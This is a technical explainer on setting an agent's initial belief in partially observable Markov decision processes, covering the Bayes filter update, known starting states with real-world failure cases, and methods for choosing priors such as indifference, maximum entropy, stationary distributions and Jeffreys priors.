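# Setting an agent's initial belief: known starting states and priors over unknown ones

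## What an initial belief is and how it enters the calculation

An initial belief is the probability distribution an agent holds over the possible states of its environment before it has acted or observed anything. An agent needs one whenever it cannot see the full state of its surroundings. For example, a robot may switch on in a corridor with several identical doors, or a doctor may have to begin treatment before the diagnosis is certain. The agent revises its belief with each new piece of evidence, so it must already have a belief when the first piece arrives. Papers usually write this starting belief as b0, and many call it the prior over the starting state.

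The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with hidden states, actions, observations, rewards and known probabilities linking them. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work, the algorithms that Smallwood and Sondik studied in 1973, and a 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, after which it spread through artificial intelligence.

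### The parts of the model

The crying baby problem, a teaching example in Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), is a POMDP with only two states. The baby is either sated or hungry, and at each time step a carer feeds it, sings to it or ignores it. In the chapter *Beliefs*, feeding always leaves the baby sated. Under the other two actions, a hungry baby stays hungry and a sated baby becomes hungry 10% of the time. These are the transition probabilities, where T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ under action a.

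The carer can observe only whether the baby cries, not whether it is hungry. A hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a full one 10% of the time, though singing makes crying a clearer sign of hunger. These percentages are observation probabilities, O(o | a, s′), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The reward falls by 10 for each step the baby is hungry, by 5 for feeding and by 0.5 for singing. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before it.

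An agent in such a problem needs some form of memory. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) retells an example from Singh and colleagues in which two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −r. An agent that always repeats the same action receives r at most once. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate, and then it receives −r only if its first guess is wrong. With discount factor γ, an agent that sees the state receives a total discounted reward of r/(1−γ), while one that alternates receives γr/(1−γ) − r in the worst case. The difference of 2r comes entirely from not knowing the starting state.

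An agent could store its complete history of actions and observations, but that record grows without limit, so the agent keeps a belief instead. Spaan explains that the belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that an agent with the right belief could not do better by remembering everything. The current belief also depends on the initial belief, so two agents with identical histories but different initial beliefs will generally hold different beliefs about the current state.

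### From one belief to the next

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. For each state s′ that the environment might now be in, Bayes' rule gives:

P(s′ | b, a, o) = P(o | b, a, s′) · P(s′ | b, a) / P(o | b, a)

The model supplies everything on the right-hand side, in three steps.

1. Predict. Push the old belief through the transitions: P(s′ | b, a) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s). This is the belief after the action and before the observation.
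2. Weight. Multiply each predicted probability by O(o | a, s′). The old belief drops out of this factor, because the observation depends only on the action and the new state.
3. Normalise. Divide by P(o | b, a), which is the sum of those products over all s′. It makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and it is also the probability that the agent gave to o before seeing it.

Put together, the update reads:

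b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

A filter is any procedure that repeats this update, exactly or approximately, as actions and observations come in. Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005), in *Probabilistic Robotics*, prove by induction that the repeated update yields the correct distribution at every step. The proof assumes that the state captures everything relevant to the future. It also assumes that actions give no extra information about the present state, a condition the book meets by treating the actions as random. Finally, it assumes that the belief at time 0 was set correctly, which the update itself does not check.

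If the division that normalizes the belief is left until the end, the weight on a state s after t steps is a sum over all possible starting states s0. Each term multiplies b0(s0) by the probability that an environment starting in s0, under the agent's actions, would produce the agent's observations and finish in s. The model and the data determine that probability, so b0 enters the calculation only through the first factor.

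### One cry, three beliefs

The carer's belief is a pair of probabilities, (sated, hungry). The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives probability above zero, so (0.5, 0.5) has both states in its support and (1, 0) has only "sated". The belief (1, 0) is a point-mass belief, which gives a single state probability 1. The initial belief b0 takes this form when the agent knows the starting state. A diffuse prior spreads probability widely because the agent knows little. With two states, the most diffuse prior is (0.5, 0.5). A prior with both states in its support is not always diffuse. For example, (0.99, 0.01) is nearly a point mass.

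The L1 distance between two beliefs is the absolute difference in probability, summed over all states. The distance from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 2, the largest possible value. Some papers call this distance total variation, and others use that name for half of it.

Kochenderfer and colleagues work through an example that starts from a uniform belief, in which the carer ignores the baby once and the baby then cries. Ignoring the baby raises the probability that it is hungry from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, which leaves a probability of 0.45 that it is sated. Multiplying each probability by the chance of crying in that state gives weights of 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 for hungry and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for sated. Dividing the hungry weight by the sum of the two, 0.485, gives a probability of 0.907 that the baby is hungry. The other rows of the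 table use the same calculation from two known starting states.

| Initial belief (sated, hungry) | Hungry, after the action | Probability given to a cry | Hungry, after the cry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.485 | 0.907 |
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.471 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

All three carers use the same model and hear the same cry, but they end with different beliefs. One is nearly sure that the baby is hungry, one leans slightly towards sated, and one was already certain of hunger and learned nothing. In general, a carer who starts with probability h on hungry ends with (0.08 + 0.72h) / (0.17 + 0.63h). A change in h has the largest effect when h is low. For example, starting at 0.1 instead of 0 raises the final probability from 0.471 to 0.652.

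Further evidence brings the beliefs from different starts closer together. The beliefs from the two known starts are at an L1 distance of 2 at first and 1.06 after the cry. If the carer ignores the baby again and it cries again, the probability that it is hungry rises to 0.898 from the sated start and 0.989 from the uniform start. Feeding makes the beliefs identical in one step, because every state then leads to sated. This convergence of beliefs from different priors is called filter stability, and not every problem has it.

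The arithmetic is the same with more states, but there is more of it. Spaan gives the example of a robot in a circular corridor of 26 positions with three identical doors, starting from a uniform b0. Its sensor is right 90% of the time, and a forward move carries it three, four or five positions. After one move and a "door" reading, the belief is concentrated in front of all three doors. After a second move and another "door" reading, it is concentrated in front of only one, because the doors are unevenly spaced. A third reading, "corridor", carries little information, and the noise in the movement spreads the belief out again.

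### The environment's distribution and the agent's belief

The true initial distribution describes how often the baby is actually hungry when the carer takes over. It is a fact about the environment, so the table alone can't show which carer is right. Suppose the baby starts hungry on one evening in five. Among the evenings when the carer ignores it once and it cries, it is hungry on 75.7%. The uniform carer, at 90.7%, overestimates the probability of hunger, and the carer who assumed a sated start, at 47.1%, underestimates it. Only a b0 of (0.8, 0.2) gives the right figure.

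The right b0 is the frequency among evenings like this one, which can differ from the overall frequency. For example, (1, 0) is a sensible start for a carer who has just watched the baby finish a bottle, because she knows more about this evening than the overall frequency reflects.

Much of the literature uses one symbol for both the distribution of starting states and the agent's initial belief. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) includes b0 in the model under the name "initial state distribution". *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) includes a separate distribution p0 of starting states but then sets b0 equal to it. Treating the two as the same is harmless as long as the agent's prior is correct, but it leaves no way to represent an incorrect prior. Spaan defines a POMDP without an initial distribution and adds b0 afterwards, as something each problem assumes. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025)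 replaces the single b0 with a set of beliefs and plans for the worst of them.

Anyone who learns the model from data has to distinguish the environment's initial distribution from the agent's initial belief. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes candidate POMDPs as code, including a guess at the initial distribution. The paper uses separate symbols for the environment's distribution ρ0, the candidate's version of it, and the belief Q that the agent updates. The filter draws its first particles (sampled states that together represent a belief) from the candidate's version, so a bad guess produces a bad initial belief b0.

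Software can blur the distinction too. In POMDPs.jl, a Julia package for building and solving POMDPs, the *Simulation Standard* treats the agent's b0 and the environment's actual starting state as separate inputs. If the user gives neither, b0 is the model's initial distribution and the starting state is drawn from it. Under the function signature in the *API Documentation*, however, the default starting state is drawn from whatever b0 the user supplied. If someone passes in a deliberately wrong b0 to see how much damage it does, and leaves out the starting state, that state is drawn from the wrong prior and the mismatch they wanted to study disappears. Specifying both inputs avoids this.

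### Observing before the first action

The belief after a first observation is also distinct from the initial belief b0, and authors differ on whether that observation comes before the first action. According to *Performance of Model Predictive Control of POMDPs* (2017), POMDPs conventionally have no initial observation, while models of nonlinear systems in control theory commonly assume one. In the act-first convention, the agent chooses its first action from b0 alone. Spaan's chapter and *ISC-POMDPs* (2025), a paper on costs that depend on the starting state, both follow this convention. Thrun and colleagues do too, in their words "through no particular motivation".

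The observe-first convention is also in current use. In *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026), the controller sees an observation Y0 before choosing its first control. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) also starts this way, and its notation is unusually clear. P1 is the distribution of the starting state, and b1(x1) is the agent's belief after it sees the first observation x1. Because b1 already includes the evidence from x1, it is not the prior.

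If the agent observes before it acts, it weights and normalises its initial belief but skips the prediction step, since no transition has happened yet. Suppose the baby cries before the carer has done anything, with the same chances of crying as before. From a uniform prior, the probability of hunger becomes 0.4 / 0.45 = 0.889, close to the 0.907 of the act-first calculation. From a known sated start, it stays at 0 because the baby has had no time step in which to become hungry. The act-first calculation included that time step and gave 0.471.

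One converts between the conventions by updating the prior on the first observation and using the result as the b0 of an act-first problem. Feeding the same observation to the filter again would then count it twice. A cry multiplies the odds of hunger by eight, so counting one cry twice from a uniform prior gives a probability of hunger of 0.985 instead of the correct 0.889. Dropping the first observation altogether loses evidence. A standard simulation in POMDPs.jl uses no initial observation. The package provides one only for policies that expect an observation in place of an initial belief, as in reinforcement learning.

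The convention also affects how well data can test a candidate's initial distribution. Six and colleagues record a first observation in every run but start scoring at the second, because no action precedes the first and the candidate makes no prediction for it. The score therefore tests the initial distribution only indirectly, after one transition has changed it.

### Why a zero stays zero

If the prediction step gives a state probability 0, the weighting step leaves it at 0 whatever the observation, because Bayes' rule multiplies the predicted probability by the observation's likelihood. A state outside the support of b0 can therefore gain positive probability only if the agent gives positive probability to some other state that can transition into it.

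The carer who was sure the baby was sated gave hungry an initial probability of 0, yet she finished at 0.471. The prediction step moved 0.10 onto hungry before the baby cried, so the likelihood of the cry had a nonzero probability to multiply. For the carer who was sure the baby was hungry, the prediction step changes nothing while she ignores the baby, because a hungry baby never becomes sated on its own. Her belief would still be (0, 1) after a hundred quiet steps, and only feeding the baby would change it.

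Thrun and colleagues' example of a robot facing a door illustrates how an initial probability of zero differs from a small one. The door is open or closed, and only the robot can change it. The robot's sensor reads "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. If the robot starts out certain that the door is closed and only looks, the probability of an open door is still exactly 0 after ten "open" readings. If that probability starts at 0.01 instead, each "open" reading triples the odds, and five in a row raise it to 0.71. The certain robot can also push the door, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8. The prediction step then raises the probability of an open door from 0 to 0.8, and a single "open" reading raises it to 0.92.

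Whether an agent can recover from a mistaken zero in its initial belief depends on how the state changes, and in some problems the relevant part of the state never changes. Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which the present state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so the support of a belief never grows. One case is an agent that sees its surroundings but does not know which of several fixed environments it is in. If b0 gives the true environment probability 0, experience can never correct the error. In a fully deterministic POMDP, where actions and sensors involve no chance, all of the agent's uncertainty comes from the initial belief.

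A support that is too narrow can also stop the calculation. If the agent observes something to which its belief gave probability 0, the normalising step divides zero by zero, so Fijalkow and colleagues define the update only for observations that are possible under the current belief. The textbook code of Kochenderfer and colleagues instead returns a uniform belief. This workaround keeps the program running, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. If the robot had a perfect sensor and was certain that the door was closed, but then saw it open, the code would return 0.5 for each state even though the sensor had shown that the door was open. It would also discard the clearest sign the agent could get that its b0, or some other part of its model, was wrong.

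The original noisy sensor never triggers the patch. A closed door sometimes reads "open", so every reading remains possible and the filter runs without an error. The mistake shows up only in the normalising constants, because the robot keeps assigning probability 0.2 to a reading that an open door produces with probability 0.6.

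## When the starting state is known

An agent can reasonably start from a point-mass belief when the starting state is known from outside the filter, for example because someone reset the environment, the designers chose the start in advance, or a measurement identified it. Any of these can go wrong, and it is best to catch the error before the first action, because a true state that starts with probability zero may never gain any.

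### Grounds for certainty, and how they fail

A physical reset returns the environment to the same condition before each run. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests robot-arm controllers around the clock. After each trial, a second controller, trained on about 100 demonstrations, returns the drawer, cloth or toy eggplant to its starting position. This reset sometimes fails, so a classifier checks the scene, and the system reruns the reset if necessary and alerts a person if repeated attempts fail. Over 24 hours and about 850 trials, people intervened three times.

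The classifier makes mistakes too. In 50 trials of moving the eggplant into a blue sink, the team found three where the reset had failed but the system recorded a success, presumably because the eggplant was already in the sink. The team also varies the eggplant's position on purpose, so even after a successful reset, the agent can be certain only that the eggplant is out of the sink, and its exact position is still uncertain.

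A starting state that designers fix in advance may be wrong for a particular run. This happened to an Ariane 5 rocket on 25 January 2018. Its inertial units track motion and orientation from a preset starting direction. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), the mission needed an alignment of 70°, but the units were set to 90°, the usual value for such launches. The rocket veered 20° to the south from the first seconds of flight. Arianespace (2018), the launch company, reported that the rocket and its flight program worked perfectly, yet the two satellites ended up in an orbit inclined at 20° instead of 3°.

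The standard quality checks missed the wrong value, and ESA noted that the simulator test before each launch doesn't verify a few parameters of this kind. A useful check compares the specified starting state with an independent source, such as the trajectory required for this mission.

A measurement can identify the starting state, but the agent may misread or miscopy the value. At Sydney Airport on 10 March 2015, the captain of an Airbus A330 copied his gate's coordinates from a sign into the navigation system. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X, 9M-XXM, Sydney Airport* traces the flight's navigation problems to the longitude, which he entered as 15° 19.8′ east instead of 151° 9.8′ east. That placed the aircraft off Cape Town, about 11,000 km away. An inertial system calculates each position from the previous one, so the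 error persisted. Satellite positioning did not correct it, because the system discarded the satellite position whenever it differed greatly from the inertial one. After take-off, the aircraft turned towards the departure path of a parallel runway.

Several checks could have caught the error on the ground. The navigation system stores its last position and estimates its latitude while aligning. The latitude was correct, so only the stored position could have exposed the mistake. The system probably displayed a warning, but it resembled a routine message. The crew could also have compared the aircraft's position on the map display with the runway. An upgrade that this aircraft lacked automatically rejects a typed position that disagrees with the satellite position.

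### Deterministic moves

If the agent knows its starting state s0, and each action has exactly one possible result in each state, the prediction step moves all of the probability from s0 to a single next state. The observation that follows cannot change this belief. The same happens at every later step, so the agent always knows its state without needing observations.

Planning then reduces to the fully observed case. The agent needs only a sequence of actions that it can carry out without observing anything, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an open-loop plan. Finding the best sequence is a shortest-path problem. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012) calls the version with known start and goal states the simplest model of sequential decision-making, which standard search algorithms can solve.

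Knowing the starting state can make planning much easier. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, call planning trivial when the transitions and the start are both deterministic. In contrast, finding an optimal policy for a general POMDP is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Both conditions matter, since an agent that doesn't know where it started is still uncertain of its state after deterministic moves.

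The drawback is that the agent has no reason to check its position as it follows the plan. A robot that believes it is in cell 0 of a corridor will plan five moves to reach a door at cell 5. If it started in cell 1, it will stop at cell 6, still certain it is at the door.

### Noisy moves

With noisy transitions, even a correct point mass spreads out. Suppose a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor, and each forward move independently succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. After n moves, the robot is where it intended to be with probability 0.8ⁿ, because every move must have succeeded. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses an office robot whose moves succeed 90% of the time.

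| Moves ordered | Exactly where intended, 80% success | Exactly where intended, 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The known start is still useful after ten moves. The first robot is most likely in cell 8, with probability 0.30, and has a 0.88 probability of being somewhere in cells 7 to 10. Its belief has become less certain, but it is still accurate if the start and the success rate are right. The belief also helps the robot plan. If it cannot see and wants to stop in cell 10, ordering twelve moves instead of ten raises its chance of success from 0.11 to 0.28.

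In some environments, an agent can become nearly certain of its state again without observing anything. If the corridor ends in a wall at cell 5, ten commands to move forward leave the robot against the wall with probability 0.994. The same commands work at least as well from any other cell in the corridor, so they can serve as a physical reset.

A measurement that identifies the state also returns the belief to a point mass. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes* (Mansourifard, Javidi and Krishnamachari, 2017) studies a controller that tries to match a hidden level, such as the capacity of a network. If the controller chooses too high a level, it incurs a penalty but learns the true level exactly. Otherwise it learns only that the true level is at least as high as its choice. Between exact readings, the best plan depends only on the last level revealed and when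 the controller saw it.

In the example with levels 0, 1 and 2, a controller that has just seen level 0 with seven steps left should choose 0 twice and then 1 for the remaining steps, unless it gets another exact reading. With three steps left, it should choose 0 throughout. Its belief at the third step is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the value of a new reading, which is higher when there is more time to use it.

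A known start therefore lets an agent ignore its sensors for a while, which planners can exploit. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) marks each step of a plan as either using or ignoring the next observation. A plan that ignores every observation is fully open-loop, and using every observation gives the ordinary POMDP.

### Starts that are partly known

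Often the agent knows some variables at the start but not others. A robot with a compass but no satellite positioning knows which way it faces but not where it is. A mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) represents such problems by splitting the state into a visible part x and a hidden part y. If the agent sees x0 at the start, its initial belief is:

b0(x, y) = b0(y | x0) if x = x0, and 0 otherwise

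When the agent observes only part of the starting state, its initial belief is a point mass at the observed value x0 for the visible part and a prior conditioned on x0 for the hidden part. To get the conditional prior from a joint one, the agent discards every state whose visible part differs from x0 and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (2013) uses the same elimination with degrees of possibility in place of probabilities.

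The split reduces the computation needed for planning. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues consider an underwater vehicle with 100 horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, or 12,500 states. If a pressure sensor and a gyroscope reveal depth and orientation, the planner needs beliefs over only the 100 positions, with a separate set of beliefs for each of the 125 combinations of depth and orientation. In *A Closer Look at MOMDPs*, Araya-López, Thomas and colleagues (2010) show that this loses nothing when x really is visible. Recent work applies the split to other problems, including *Learning to Trust* (2025), which treats an adviser's reliability as hidden, and *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026), which uses a MOMDP to revise completion times.

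Ong and colleagues also have a method for sensors too noisy to reveal the state. They let x be the sensor's reading and y the offset between that reading and the true position. The agent always knows the reading, so a point mass on x is correct, and the uncertainty about the position is uncertainty about y.

The prior on the hidden part has to be conditional on the visible part. Suppose a delivery robot starts at dock A or dock B with equal probability. It faces north 90% of the time at A and 20% of the time at B. If its compass reads north, the probability of dock A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. A designer who treats heading and dock as independent would leave that probability at 0.5.

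Correlations among the hidden variables can be just as useful. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) tests cars that must infer the traits of nearby drivers. When the traits were uncorrelated, planners that handled uncertainty more fully performed significantly better. When they were fully correlated, observing a few traits revealed the rest, and even a planner that used only the average of its belief came close to the upper bound on performance. A planner whose prior wrongly made the traits independent would lose this advantage.

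Even when variables are independent at the start, the agent may need to track them jointly afterwards. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and reports that they match. Each coin still has a 50% chance of heads, so an agent that stores only the two separate probabilities learns nothing from the report. If it later sees that one coin is heads, it will still give the other a 50% chance of heads, when it should be certain.

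Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space*, measures this loss in a task where several hidden variables together determine what the agent observes. The variables start independent and uniform, so an observer that updates them jointly and one that updates them separately begin with the same correct prior. Updating them separately gave less accurate answers, and the gap grew with the number of interacting variables. With two variables, further evidence pushed a substantial share of runs towards the wrong answer, and the probability of the right answer fell below chance.

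### When "known" should become "very probable"

Treating a nearly known variable as known makes a plan look better than it is. Ong and colleagues suggest this shortcut for a robot that searches for a target and is only slightly uncertain about its own position. They show that the resulting estimate is an upper bound on the true optimal return, because the calculation assumes information the robot lacks. To address this, they suggest planning as though the robot's position were known but keeping a belief over both the robot's and the target's positions while acting.

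If a reset fails with probability ε, and acting as if it had succeeded would then do harm H, the expected harm of treating the start as known is εH. When εH exceeds the added loss from guarding against failure, the agent should give other starting states a small probability in b0.

Suppose a robot arm's resets fail unnoticed 6% of the time, the rate in the 50 eggplant trials. Starting a run after a failed reset wastes 40 minutes. An extra check takes 1 minute, catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm after 5% of good resets. After each alarm, redoing the reset takes another 5 minutes and succeeds. The table gives the expected minutes lost per run.

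| Initial probability that the reset worked | Start at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| 0.94 | 2.40 | 1.75 |

With a point mass on the expected starting state, the planner calculates no benefit from the check and never makes it. With a probability of 0.94 on that state, it checks first and saves about 40 seconds per run. Checking and skipping the check break even at a failure rate of 3.9%. Three failures in 50 trials are too few to show whether the true rate is above that, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

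The remaining 6% of the probability should go to the states that a failed reset leaves behind, such as the eggplant still in the sink. A passed check lowers the chance of failure to about 0.7%, not zero. For the same reason, a Kalman filter, which tracks a mean and a variance, should start with a small variance instead of zero.

If the harm were a hundred times larger, the check would be worthwhile at any failure rate above about 1 in 2,900. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than that, a team would need about 8,600 verified resets in a row without a failure, which would take ten days at the pace of Zhou and colleagues. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate may not be constant, because the same arm does the resets and their robot's performance dropped after about eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors.

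## Choosing a prior when the starting state is unknown

If no reset, preset value or measurement identifies the starting state, the designer has to choose how to distribute the initial belief over several states. Many papers use a uniform prior, which gives each state the same probability. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that authors often assume one when the agent has no other information, and *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) describes it as typical.

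Designers usually know more than a uniform prior expresses. They can bring that knowledge in by working in this order:

1. List every state the agent could start in.
2. Condition on the fact that someone or something switched the agent on.
3. Choose a method for turning the remaining knowledge into probabilities.
4. Hedge against the chance that the method has undervalued some states.
5. Check what the resulting prior predicts.

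### Listing the possible starts

A state missing from the list of possible starting states gets probability 0, and the filter may never correct that. The list should therefore include untidy starts, such as a task left half-finished by a power cut or a machine that someone has moved.

The prior should assign zero probability to starting states that known facts rule out. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, describes a quantity that cannot exceed 6. A conventional statistical analysis that ignores this limit might give a best estimate of 8, with a 90% interval from 7 to 9. A prior that gives zero probability to everything above 6 prevents such a result, whatever the data. A starting state that is merely rare should still get some probability, since only a fact that rules a state out justifies a zero.

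### Conditioning on being switched on

Suppose a machine is broken 25% of the time. Its operators call a repair agent in 90% of broken periods, and in 10% of working periods because of false alarms. The agent exists in this situation only because someone called it, so its prior for "broken" should be:

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.300 = 0.75

The call multiplies the odds of a fault by nine, the ratio of the two calling rates. If the operators called during 30% of working periods instead of 10%, the ratio would be three and the prior would be 50%. An agent that starts on a timer, regardless of the machine's condition, should keep the original 25% prior.

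Search by smell works the same way, because a searcher often sets out after detecting an odour. *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (2023) starts with a uniform belief about the source's location, draws a first detection at random, and updates the belief on that detection to get b0. Where detections vary in strength, each strength produces a different b0.

An event used to set the prior has to be one that really happened. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) considers imposing an artificial detection at time 0. The agent would then start out strongly believing that the source was only a few grid points away, which was far from true. The paper instead lets the agent wait for a real detection, though it concedes that this choice isn't obviously better.

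Designers can also count the activation twice. If the 75% comes from records of earlier repair calls, it already reflects the operators' habits. Multiplying the odds by nine again would raise the prior to 96%.

### Equal probabilities

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to states when there is no reason to favour one over another. The best argument for it is symmetry. If the labels on the states carry no information, swapping them should not change the belief, and only the uniform distribution stays the same under every swap.

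A uniform prior depends on how the designer divides the states. Suppose a robot starts in an unknown room of a building whose three floors have 2, 10 and 20 rooms. The first floor has a probability of 1/3 if all floors are equally likely, but 2/32, or 1/16, if all rooms are. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, call this the partitioning paradox. They don't consider it a serious problem in practice, because scientific judgement can identify a meaningful level of detail, and the structure of a decision may determine which level matters.

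In the building, the right prior depends on how robots come to be in rooms. If a porter picks a floor at random and then a room on it, the right probability is 1/3. If every room has its own robot and a power cut restarts one of them at random, it is 1/16. Either way, the designer has used a fact about the building, so the equal probabilities no longer express pure ignorance.

Continuous states have the same problem. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, retells a puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The probability that a side is at most 1 cm is 1/2 under a uniform prior on length, 1/4 under one on face area, and 1/8 under one on volume. Length might seem the natural measure for a cube, so Norton prefers an example in which neither description has any claim to be more natural. A mixture contains wine and water, with at most twice as much of one as of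 the other. A uniform prior on the ratio of water to wine gives a probability of 1/3 that there is at least as much wine as water, while a uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 2/3.

A prior with density proportional to 1/x treats the two ratios alike and gives 1/2. However, Norton shows that a quantity known only to lie between 0 and 1 has many equally symmetric redescriptions, and that no single probability distribution stays the same under all of them. He concludes that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. He instead assigns the same degree of belief to every claim that could be true or false, including a claim and its parts, so degrees of belief are no longer additive.

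*Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* considers a robot that enters a room for the first time and must find the exit. No frequency describes where the exit is, so the paper gives every position a possibility of 1, whether or not it is likely. This represents ignorance more faithfully than a uniform prior does, but the agent can no longer rank actions by expected return, which requires probabilities.

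A uniform prior can also distort behaviour when the designer chose the limits of the state space for convenience. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, a searcher given a uniform prior over a box tended to explore the whole box to find its boundaries, which would not exist for a real searcher outdoors.

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) acknowledges that even the uniform distribution, which it uses to update beliefs from images, introduces some information. It therefore also justifies the update as pooling two opinions, one from the previous belief and the known dynamics and the other from the image. This second justification supports the update rule but cannot supply the initial belief b0, because there is no previous belief to pool at the start.

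### Maximum entropy

Sometimes the designer knows an average but not the full distribution. Suppose a lift stops at positions 1, 2 and 3, and its average position at the start of a shift is 2.5. Many distributions have this average, including (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 0.75), but each of these two rules out a position without evidence. Among the distributions that match the known average, the maximum entropy method picks the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s), which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

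For a single known average, the solution has the form p(s) ∝ exp(λs), so each position's probability is a fixed multiple r of the one before. Setting the average to 2.5 gives:

(1 + 2r + 3r²) / (1 + r + r²) = 2.5, so r² − r − 3 = 0 and r = 2.303

The three probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If no average is known, the same method returns the uniform prior.

Jaynes argues that this choice assumes nothing beyond the stated information. He also gives a counting argument. Among 100 shifts with an average of 2.5, the counts 12, 26 and 62 can occur in about 60 trillion times as many orders as the counts 25, 0 and 75. If the average is the only thing constraining the starts, frequencies close to the maximum entropy solution are by far the most likely. If the observed frequencies keep differing from that solution, something else must also be constraining the starts. Jaynes cites physics around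 1900, when the failed predictions of such a calculation were an early clue to quantum theory.

The method treats the average of 2.5 as exact, even if someone computed it from four shifts, so any error in the average carries over to the prior. If the lift happened to be at position 3 on all four shifts, the average would be 3 and the method would return a point mass at that position. The method is also subject to the partitioning paradox, since it starts from a uniform distribution over whatever states the designer listed.

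Kass and Wasserman report a further objection, from Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose the average roll of a die is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives a uniform prior, and the agent then learns that the latest roll is odd. Updating the prior by Bayes' rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. Adding "odd" as a second constraint and maximising entropy again gives 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because the average must still be 3.5. These answers conflict, so it matters when the agent uses each procedure. For an initial belief, it is sensible to use maximum entropy once, on averages that hold across many starts, and Bayes' rule for everything the agent learns about this particular start.

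### The long-run distribution of an ongoing process

An agent may join a process that has been running for some time. If a machine breaks with probability 0.05 on each working day, and its owners fix it with probability 0.15 on each broken day, the share of time it spends broken settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. This is the stationary distribution, which the transition step of the filter leaves unchanged:

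π(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s) · π(s)

The stationary distribution is a good prior for an agent that arrives at an arbitrary moment, because it comes from the same transition probabilities the agent plans with and needs no separate guess. The repair agent in the earlier example arrives because of a call, not at an arbitrary moment, so it should start from this 25% and then condition on the call.

These transitions use the actions of whoever ran the process before the agent arrived. If the previous owners had fixed broken machines with probability 0.45 a day, the long-run chance of a machine being broken would be 10%. An agent that computed its prior from its own future policy would be assuming that it had already been running the process. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) studies a learning algorithm that needs the hidden state to settle into stable long-run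 behaviour while the algorithm explores.

The long-run figure of 25% also applies only after the process has had time to settle. If an engineer left the machine in working order k days ago, the probability that it is now broken is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ), which is 5% after one day and 22% after ten. An agent that knows the date of the last service should use this probability instead of 25%. Some processes never settle on a single distribution. In a factory with a weekly cycle, the distribution varies by day, so an agent that always starts on Monday needs the Monday distribution. If a machine can have a permanent manufacturing defect, its long-run distribution depends on whether it has the defect.

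### Jeffreys and reference priors

In the 1940s, the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for continuous quantities that gives equivalent priors however the quantity is expressed. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values. For an unknown probability θ that a machine is broken, the Fisher information from one inspection is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2). A designer who works with probabilities and one who works with odds therefore start from equivalent priors, which they would not do if each chose a uniform prior.

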